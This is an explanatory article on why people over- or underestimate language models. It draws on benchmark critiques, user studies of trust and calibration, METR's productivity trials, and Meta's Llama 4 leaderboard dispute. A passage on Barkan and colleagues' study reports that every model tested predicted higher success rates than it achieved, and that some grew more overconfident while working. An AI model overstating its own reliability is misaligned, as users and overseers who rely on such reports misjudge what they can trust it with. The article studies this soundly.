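# How and why people misjudge what language models can do

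## What it means to misjudge a language model's capability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to write software, draft letters, look up the law and think through a diagnosis. Anyone who gives a model such a task relies on an estimate, usually unstated, of how likely it is to get the task right. So does a hospital when it buys a system, or a regulator when it writes a rule. Many of these estimates are too high and some are too low, and the same person can make both mistakes about the same model.

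*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains how these models work. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that the developer sets in training. In the first stage of training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, the training data. Further training on sample answers and people's ratings of answers adjusts the same weights so that the model answers questions instead of merely continuing a document. After that, ordinary conversation with the model doesn't change the weights. The training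 cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data.

A prompt is the text that a model receives when someone uses it. Besides the user's question, the prompt usually includes standing instructions and the conversation so far, and often documents or search results, which the product around the model adds. These additions can make a large difference. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 out of 1 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Whether a model can answer questions about genes therefore depends on which tools it has.

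Lin complains that people tend to skip that step. Some learn that the model predicts the next token and conclude that it can't do anything difficult. Others read its fluent first-person prose and conclude that it has a mind. A bookkeeper can't use either conclusion to work out how many invoices out of a hundred the model will file correctly.

Researchers usually measure and compare models' capabilities with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions with an answer key or a few hundred programming jobs with automatic checks. As Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?*, a benchmark stands in for tasks that are similar but not identical to its items, so a high score means little without a reason to think it predicts performance on those tasks. Fodor thought there rarely was such a reason, and also argued that the models of early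 2025 lacked robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced those, but the point about benchmarks applies however strong the models are.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how fast the models improve. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports rapid gains by public models in abilities relevant to AI research and development. METR had earlier found that the length of task leading models could complete, measured by how long people take, doubled every four months, and some abilities are still growing exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models still do worse at work that calls for judgement. When METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations, the staff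 found none of the results useful.

### The claim that users misestimate models

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) write in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of 18 open problems, that a model's true capabilities are hard to estimate, especially for people who don't know how brittle machine learning can be. They list four things that may lead a user to misjudge those capabilities. Developers exaggerate what their models can do. The training data may contain worked examples of a task that the model supposedly performs without examples (task contamination). Some tasks and domains are rare in the data. And a model's performance can change with the wording of the prompt.

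The "may" in that sentence is appropriate because the sentence lists causes without measuring their effect on anyone. A model can score too high on a contaminated test without any user believing the score. Anwar and colleagues leave open to what extent users can accurately perceive how reliable a model's outputs are, and whether their judgement improves with use. They propose studying whether people can forecast which problems a particular model will fail on, and they expect to learn more from studies of one use or domain than from attempts to reach a general verdict. They also ask what could help besides changing the model, such as teaching users before they start.

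*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that users tend to overestimate how reliable a language model's answers are, and that a phrase such as "I am sure" in an answer significantly raises their trust in it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study with 192 participants, found that people adjust their trust to the context after they encounter false answers. Experience therefore seems to change trust, but to find out whether it makes trust more accurate, a researcher must compare how often a person expects the model to succeed with how often it does.

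### Capability and reliability

The claim in the survey is about capabilities, while the open questions are about reliability, and these can come apart. Capability is what a model can do on a kind of task when someone asks it well and equips it well. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on that kind of task in ordinary use. (Researchers have no agreed definition of capability, as Anwar and colleagues note; this one stays close to the common practice of inferring it from performance on tasks.)

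The same model can look impressive in a demonstration and be unreliable in daily use. Suppose that a model has a 60% chance of succeeding each time it attempts a certain task, and that the attempts are independent. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A developer who records five attempts and shows the best one will nearly always have a success to show. An office that needs the task done every weekday will get through a whole week without a failure about one week in thirteen.

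A real model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. Its overall success rate in that range was therefore somewhere near a half. That rate is a poor estimate of its chance on most of the individual tasks, so someone who knew it exactly could still give the model the wrong tasks.

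Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of variation across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They use "reliability" in a different sense, which deliberately excludes the success rate. They measure whether repeated runs agree, whether performance holds up when the instructions or the surrounding software change slightly, and whether the model's stated confidence matches its results. To measure agreement between runs, they ran each task five times, computed (2p − 1)² from the share of successes p, and averaged over all tasks. The value is 1 for a task where the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one where it succeeds half the time. A model that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so consistency can't replace a success rate.

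The main finding is that accuracy rose much faster than the combined reliability score. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but barely changed on GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and file handling. Recent models' confidence matched their results noticeably better than that of earlier models. Two benchmarks with one software set-up each are a narrow base for a claim about the whole industry. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that models become more dependable whenever their accuracy scores rise.

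### The error and its three gaps

The error in a capability estimate is the success rate a person expects from a model minus the rate the model achieves on that person's own tasks. A positive error is an overestimate, and a negative error is an underestimate. The error is measured on the person's own tasks because their decision depends on how well the model does those tasks. A manager who expects 90% success because the model scored 90% on a benchmark may be badly wrong about how often it will succeed at the manager's work, even if the benchmark score is accurate.

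Between the belief and the outcome lie two other numbers. One is the published score, which the developer or a tester reports on a benchmark. The other is the score that the same model would get on a clean test of the same material, with items that it cannot have met in training and an answer key without mistakes. Write b for the belief, p for the published score, c for the clean score and s for success on the user's tasks, all as percentages. Then

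b − s = (b − p) + (p − c) + (c − s).

This holds for any values because p and c cancel. The belief gap is b − p, the test gap is p − c, and the transfer gap is c − s.

A hypothetical bookkeeper wants a model to assign invoices to the right accounts and expects it to get 95 in 100 right. The developer has published a score of 90 on a bookkeeping benchmark. On fresh questions of the same kind, written after the training cutoff, the model would score 82. On the bookkeeper's own invoices, which have odd suppliers and missing details, it scores 65. The belief gap is 5 points (95 − 90), the test gap is 8 (90 − 82) and the transfer gap is 17 (82 − 65), for a total error of 30 points. Reading the published score more carefully would remove only 5 of those points. More than half of the error comes from the transfer gap, which even the most careful scrutiny of the benchmark would not have revealed.

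The causes of misjudgment that Anwar and colleagues list act at different points. Contaminated training data widen the test gap. A rare domain widens the transfer gap, because the score comes mostly from more common material. Exaggeration widens the belief gap when advertisers claim more than the score supports, and it inflates the published score when the developer picks a flattering test. Prompt wording can have an effect twice, through the tester's phrasing and through the user's.

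The transfer gap also depends on what people do with the model's answers. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors who used conventional resources. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than the conventional group, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that used the model's solo score to predict how well its doctors would do with the model would have overestimated their score by 14 points. A later trial used the same cases, but the doctor and the model each assessed them independently before the model produced a synthesis. Doctors in that trial reached 82–85% accuracy, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

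Any of the gaps can be negative. A cautious user may expect less than the published score. The published score may also be too low. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, and the models' accuracy rose significantly without them. Finally, the user's tasks may be easier than the test. The table compares the bookkeeper with two more invented people, a wary colleague with the same invoices and an office manager who wants routine letters from a different model. That model's only published score comes from a very hard writing benchmark with some faulty items.

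| | Belief | Published score | Clean score | Own tasks | Belief gap | Test gap | Transfer gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 95 | 90 | 82 | 65 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 30 |
| Wary colleague | 65 | 90 | 82 | 65 | −25 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| Office manager | 60 | 45 | 50 | 85 | 15 | −5 | −35 | −25 |

The office manager trusts the model more than its published score warrants but still underestimates its capability by 25 points. Underestimates have their own causes, such as tests that fail to bring out what a model can do.

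The bookkeeper can find the total error without knowing the published score or the clean score, by writing down an expectation, checking a sample of invoices by hand and comparing the two. A small sample gives only a rough answer. If the true rate is 65%, a check of 50 invoices will give a figure between about 52% and 78% nineteen times in twenty, and a check of 400 will narrow that range to about five points either way. But the bookkeeper can't tell from the sample where the error came from, and that matters as soon as anything changes. The wary colleague got the invoices exactly right by taking 25 points off the published score. If the colleague applies the same rule to another job, where the published score is again 90 but the clean score is 89 and the model succeeds 88 times in 100, the colleague will expect 65 and be 23 points too low.

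## How people judge a model from their own experience of it

Most users who haven't checked a sample of a model's work still have some experience to judge it by. They have seen it get a few things right or wrong, read its explanations, and formed an impression of how much time it saves them. Researchers have tested what people conclude from such evidence, mostly with models released between late 2022 and 2025. Newer models succeed much more often, so the success rates in these experiments are out of date, but the way people reason from what they see has probably changed less.

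### From a few answers to many

A user who sees a model solve a university physics problem will probably trust it with school arithmetic, but will conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such inferences the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen its answer to a different question x′.

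The rule matters because users choose which questions a model gets. The designers of a benchmark fix the share p(x) of each question x in advance, and the model's score is

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 if the model's answer f(x) is right and 0 if it is wrong. In use, the success rate is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of question x among the questions that people decide to give to model f. A better model gets more answers right. But people also give it different questions, and if they choose badly, its success rate can fall.

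Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that the second can do all of mathematics. If the user has equally many questions of the three kinds, they give the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers 100% of them correctly. They give the second model all the questions, and it answers 67% correctly. The second model is therefore less accurate in use, although it can answer every question that the first can. But for every 100 arithmetic questions, it also gives the user 100 extra right answers along with 100 wrong ones, so the user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

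The paper proves that such a reversal is possible whenever one model can answer everything that another can, provided that neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof is about possible users, so the researchers ran a survey to learn about real ones. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question, and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, tasks that are difficult for language models. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change someone's mind, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972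 judgements, in which related questions are much more common than they would be by chance.

People react more to mistakes than to successes. BERT predicts a 46% chance that someone will revise an estimate of what a model can do after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. People hardly change their view of whether a model can do advanced chemistry when it answers an easy question about colours correctly, but they are more likely to when it gets the question wrong.

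Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models, from Alpaca, a small model with 7 billion weights, to GPT-4. In one of the mismatches, Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality. People who saw this became more confident that it could say which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong, but it failed to do so.

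Vafa and colleagues scored each model by averaging yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b) over pairs of questions and rescaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. In the formula, b is the belief that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how heavily wrong answers count. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely than not to succeed, and an α of 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.569) and Alpaca the lowest (0.466). With α at 99, Alpaca had the highest (0.392) and GPT-4 the lowest (0.379). The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

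The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. With α at 99, nearly all of the weight falls on the questions that a model gets wrong, so the score is close to 1 minus the average belief on those questions. That average is a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, which is a large overestimate, but the two models differ by only a percentage point or two. The beliefs are also BERT's predictions of what people would think after seeing a single earlier answer, and the score doesn't simulate people refusing to use a model when their belief is below 99%.

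People also carry beliefs about a model from one kind of task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 participants a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% of the time at planning trips and 90% of the time at answering questions about pictures. Everyone did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. Participants whose belief about the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. This was unhelpful because the assistant's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the next. With a real model, some carrying over is sensible, since a stronger model tends to be better at many tasks, though not by the same amount on each.

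### Expecting the model to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation of why a silly mistake lowers people's opinion of a model so much. People know roughly how hard a question is for other people, and they expect the same questions to be hard for a model, a habit the paper calls human projection. Judging ability this way works well for people. A pupil who can't add fractions is unlikely to solve a quadratic equation, so failure on an easy question is strong evidence of low ability, and success on a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. But a language model may fail at something easy and still be excellent at something hard.

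The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren. They measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, against 67% for the average person, and its chance of success was unrelated to human difficulty. Then 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 others predicted that of a random person, all with a reward for accuracy. For each additional point of difficulty, the expected success rate fell by 0.65 points for a person and by 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Participants would therefore expect ChatGPT to do about 13 points worse on a problem that 60% of people get wrong than on one that 20% get wrong, when the true difference was about zero. Human difficulty affected predictions for ChatGPT about half as much as predictions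 for a person, so participants evidently judged ChatGPT partly, but not entirely, as they would a person.

They also revised their beliefs as the theory predicts. An error on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than an error on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised them more than a success on an easy one.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that ChatGPT 3.5 represents newer models. If a model solves nearly every problem in such a collection, people can't misjudge it as much, and the remaining mistake is to underestimate it on the hard problems.

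Projection can also make people give up on a good product. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot that advises parents on the website ParentData.org. They paired real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood essentially the same question in different ways. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding was more like one a person might make. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, explaining where in the car to install one is a more humanlike error than discussing brands of baby food. In the experiment, 451 current or expecting parents saw the more humanlike errors and 454 saw the stranger ones. The stranger errors lowered belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the humanlike ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger errors chose a link to the chatbot over links to articles, compared with 49% of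 the other group.

Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers very useful, so those who turned away from it probably gave up something that would have helped them. It is less clear that they reasoned badly. Someone who asks a chatbot about car seats and gets advice on baby food has learned that it can answer entirely off topic, and could reasonably worry about that more than about an answer that was wrong but close to the question.

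People expect a model to share their tastes as well as their difficulties. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied decisions that have no right answer, where "alignment" means that a model chooses as its user would. In January 2025 they had 300 people in the United States make choices about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. The same people then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average for a user facing the same problems, with a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the truth. In one problem, they could give a stranger some of their 100 tokens. They gave 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32. It gave 49, so their prediction was only about a fifth of the way from their own average to the model's.

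He and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 means it equals the model's choice. Predictions for the nine problems that participants had also faced themselves scored between 0.08 and 0.20. The scale ignores direction, so in one case it makes the participants' predictions look better than they were. Participants staked 32 tokens out of 100 on a risky bet and predicted that GPT-4o would stake 36, but it staked 12.

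Participants' predictions also leaned towards their own choices. For each unit that a participant's choice was above the average, their prediction rose by 0.15 to 0.49 units, depending on the problem. The researchers expect this tendency to persist as models improve. If a model gives everyone the same answer to the same prompt, users who want different things will still expect different answers.

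Participants with more experience of generative AI predicted no better, and He and colleagues found no evidence that they projected much less. But their experience was of the wrong kind for this task, since a person who uses a chatbot to write emails never finds out how it would split money with a stranger. The average participant used such tools on two days a week, didn't know which model the predictions concerned, and got no feedback during the experiment. General familiarity with AI therefore seems unlikely to stop people from projecting, but the experiment didn't test whether repeatedly seeing a model's actual choices would.

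### Reading confidence from prose

A user who doesn't know a model's track record can still read its answer and judge whether it sounds right. The model's developer could judge better, because for a multiple-choice question, software can read the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. The highest of these probabilities is a measure of the model's confidence, but users don't normally see it.

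Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who saw only the question and the model's explanation. The participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects, estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on exam questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini on trivia questions. For the trivia, they measured the model's confidence by feeding each answer back to it and recording the probability it assigned to the answer being true.

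People are well calibrated if about 80% of the answers they consider 80% likely to be right are right, and likewise at other levels of confidence. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped the judgements into bands of confidence, took the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more judgements. The calibration gap is how much larger this average is for people than for the model's own probabilities. The gap was substantial for all three models, and on the exam questions it arose mainly because people were too confident.

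Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of one's general level of confidence. It is measured here by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities gave about 75% on the exam questions and 78% on the trivia, while people who had read the explanations reached only 59% or 60%. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap.

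The overconfidence is partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%. Someone who knew how accurate the models were on the whole benchmark would still have overestimated their accuracy on these questions. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because uniform overconfidence doesn't affect it.

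In a second experiment the researchers varied the explanations. Long ones (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) made people more confident than short ones (34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

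The stated degree of certainty also had a strong effect. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure", which suggests that matching the wording to the model's internal probability might help people judge its answers. Steyvers and colleagues picked out the judgements in which the two happened to match, with "not sure" on low-probability answers and "sure" on high-probability ones. Among these judgements, both gaps narrowed for all three models, without any training for the people in the experiment.

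Matching the wording to the probability improved participants' estimates but didn't change the accuracy of their own answers to the exam questions. They could now tell when the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know enough to give a better answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

A user can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this with Llama, GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before each of 1,140 programming tasks, the model had to give the probability that it would solve the task. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't.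 Newer and more capable models were generally no better at predicting their own success, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily and the ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones seemed to improve.

In another experiment, the model received nine programming contracts one at a time and could accept or decline each. It earned a dollar for a success, lost a dollar for a failure, and saw the result of every contract it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. By the ninth contract, all the models still predicted success rates above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nevertheless earned considerably more than at the start, mainly because they declined more contracts. On longer programming jobs, where the researchers asked for a new estimate after every step, the Claude Sonnet models became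 more overconfident as they worked.

In the first two experiments, the researchers switched off newer models' step-by-step reasoning, because it could have let a model solve the task before making its "prediction". They left it on for the longer jobs, where the reasoning models predicted no better than the others. In the more recent comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, the newer models' confidence fitted their results better, which gives some reason to expect progress. Barkan and colleagues' results suggest that a model's forecasts can help a user decide which tasks to give it first, but aren't reliable as success rates.

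### Judging what the model adds

Someone who works with a model every day may care less about its success rate than about how much time it saves. Time saved is harder to judge, because the worker sees how long a job took with the model but not how long it would have taken without it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that avoided this problem. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and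 Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers one of 38%.

The study had only sixteen developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. But even 2% more time is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had made, so the misjudgement is better established than the size of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the slowdown to other settings or later models. These developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half the developers had used Cursor before.

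METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Either result is compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the developers with the most to gain from AI were the least willing to take part. Some declined because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection problem worse. METR considers it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, so the 19% slowdown found in the first trial is out of date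 as an estimate of current capability.

Workers report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The reported gains in the value of their work were smaller, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times on three questions. Speed can rise more than value, for example when a researcher uses AI to quickly build a dashboard that the project hardly needed. METR still suspects that the reports are too high. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them, and is confident that both had overstated the gain. The survey didn't measure how long tasks took, so it can't show how large the typical error is. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is also far from random.

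*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) did measure people's results as well as their beliefs. The researchers gave 246 people 20 logical-reasoning questions from a law-school admission test, alongside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, which participants had to consult at least once per question. They compared the results with those of an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI, and with 100 runs of ChatGPT on its own.

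| | Average out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 9.45 |
| People with ChatGPT | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.65 |
| What people with ChatGPT thought they had scored | 16.50 |
| What they thought they would have scored without it | 11.61 |
| What they thought ChatGPT would score alone, asked before the test | 16.54 |
| The same, asked after the test | 17.74 |

Participants scored about 3.5 points higher with ChatGPT, but they overestimated their scores by about the same amount. Part of that error has little to do with AI, because they thought they would have scored 11.61 without help, 2 points more than the earlier sample did. They also thought ChatGPT had added about 5 points, when it had added about 3.5. This comparison is rough because it involves two different groups, but it suggests that participants misjudged their own ability at least as much as they misjudged the help.

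Participants also overestimated ChatGPT's score, and working with it made the error larger. Their estimate was nearly 3 points too high before the test and 4 points too high after it. (The spread of the estimates shows that a few people entered impossible scores above 20, but the estimate also rose in the subgroups where the spread shows no sign of this.) Participants saw twenty rounds of plausible reasoning but never learned which answers were right.

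People who do badly on a test usually overestimate themselves most, which is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that the effect vanished among people who used ChatGPT. A second study, with 452 people, its own comparison group and payment for accurate self-assessment, produced the same pattern of results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a later commentary, explains that without tools, the quality of people's work is a good sign of how competent they are. With AI, a beginner can produce work that looks like an expert's, so quality is no longer a good sign of competence. This explanation fits the results, though neither study tested it directly.

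People who use AI don't always overestimate their own performance. In an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared predicted and actual scores on a final test of six questions. Participants underestimated their scores, by 0.53 questions in the group that had simply used AI and by 0.93 in the group that had not. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

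### Whether practice improves the estimate

Knowing more about AI does little to prevent these misjudgments. In the admission-test study, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (the correlation was 0.21). Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy can be very technical without helping people work well with AI. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy began with higher expectations of the assistant.

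Practice can correct an estimate only if the user finds out which answers were wrong. Biswas and colleagues gave their participants this information after every round, and compared the change in their beliefs with a standard from probability theory. The standard treats a person's starting belief as if it rested on some number n₀ of earlier observations. After the t-th answer, the belief should move by

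(outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one. Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

Suppose someone expects an assistant to be right 70% of the time and gives that belief the weight of nine observations. If the first answer is wrong, the belief should fall by 7 points, to 63%. A typical participant would lower it only to 66% or 67%. Now suppose the assistant is right in three rounds out of ten, as it was on the grammar task. The belief should end at 49%, but someone who moves half as far will end at about 60%, which is twice the true rate. Slow learning accounts for only about 10 points of that error. Most of it comes from the person's initial belief, which was too firm for ten rounds to overturn.

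Dreyfuss and Raux had participants play sixty rounds, in each of which they gave a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. People succeeded 78% of the time on an easy set of problems and 23% of the time on a hard set, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. Participants then decided who should do ten more problems from each set. The best plan is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 successes out of 20. Of the 59 participants whose AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% chose this plan and 34% gave everything to the AI. Of another 58 who saw the same AI presented as a nameless "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave everything to the AI.

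Presenting an AI as human-like apparently encourages people to think that whoever is better at hard problems must be better at easy ones. Still, the mistake of the participants who gave every problem to the AI was partly understandable. If they had split thirty easy problems evenly, they would have seen about 12 successes for people and 10 for the AI, which is hardly conclusive. Their plan was also only slightly worse than the best one, with 13.2 expected successes. People learn slowly from feedback when the difference is small, and feedback in ordinary work is rarely as prompt and clear as it was in this experiment.

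Seeing a measurement of their own mistake may help people. In the 2026 survey, METR's staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff knew about the developer trial and had corrected their estimates. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their kind of work. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one of the sixteen developers finds it quite plausible that people in the trial were slower when they thought they were faster, and reports being less confident now about feeling sped up.

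## How developers' claims overstate what a model can do

People who have never tried a model on the task they have in mind rely mostly on what its developer publishes, such as test scores, leaderboard rankings or recorded demonstrations. The developer can mislead them without publishing any false figures, by choosing which version of the model to test, under what conditions, which other models to compare it with and which of its answers to show.

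### Choosing the best of many

Test scores depend partly on chance, so a developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score is likely to publish one that chance has raised. Suppose 27 versions are equally able, with a true score of 1,200, and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 1,220 on average, even though every score was measured correctly and the version that received it is no better than the other 26.

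If the luck follows a bell curve, the expected excess is σ · e(n), where σ is the standard deviation of the luck and e(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. e(n) is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty, so most of the inflation comes from the first few versions. If σ is 10 points, ten versions add about 15 points and fifty add only about 22.

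In practice the versions also differ in ability, so the winner is usually better as well as luckier. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the highest measured score is about e(n) · √(σ² + τ²) above the average, and luck accounts for σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead. With σ at 10 and τ at 20, the best of 27 versions measures about 45 points above the average, with 36 points due to ability and 9 to luck. Testing many versions is therefore a sensible way to find a good one. Only the luck inflates the published score, and a fresh test of the winner would remove it. If the developer combines the fresh results with the old ones instead, the inflation shrinks in proportion to the old results' share of the total, so half of it remains when there are as many new results as old.

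### Llama 4 and the leaderboard dispute

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by d points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. A 20-point lead means winning about 53 contests in 100, and a 100-point lead about 64.

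When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard, enough for second place. The announcement said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that Meta released to the public. The software developer Simon Willison, who follows such launches closely, missed those words and had to add a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

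Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had correctly put "Experimental" in the name of its entry. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and it also changed its rules. The score of 1417 may have been accurate for the customised model, but it was useless as an estimate for the version people could download.

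Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. The researchers examined data on two million contests and 243 models, and argued that LMArena let a few favoured companies test many versions and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper.

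They also tried the practice themselves by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

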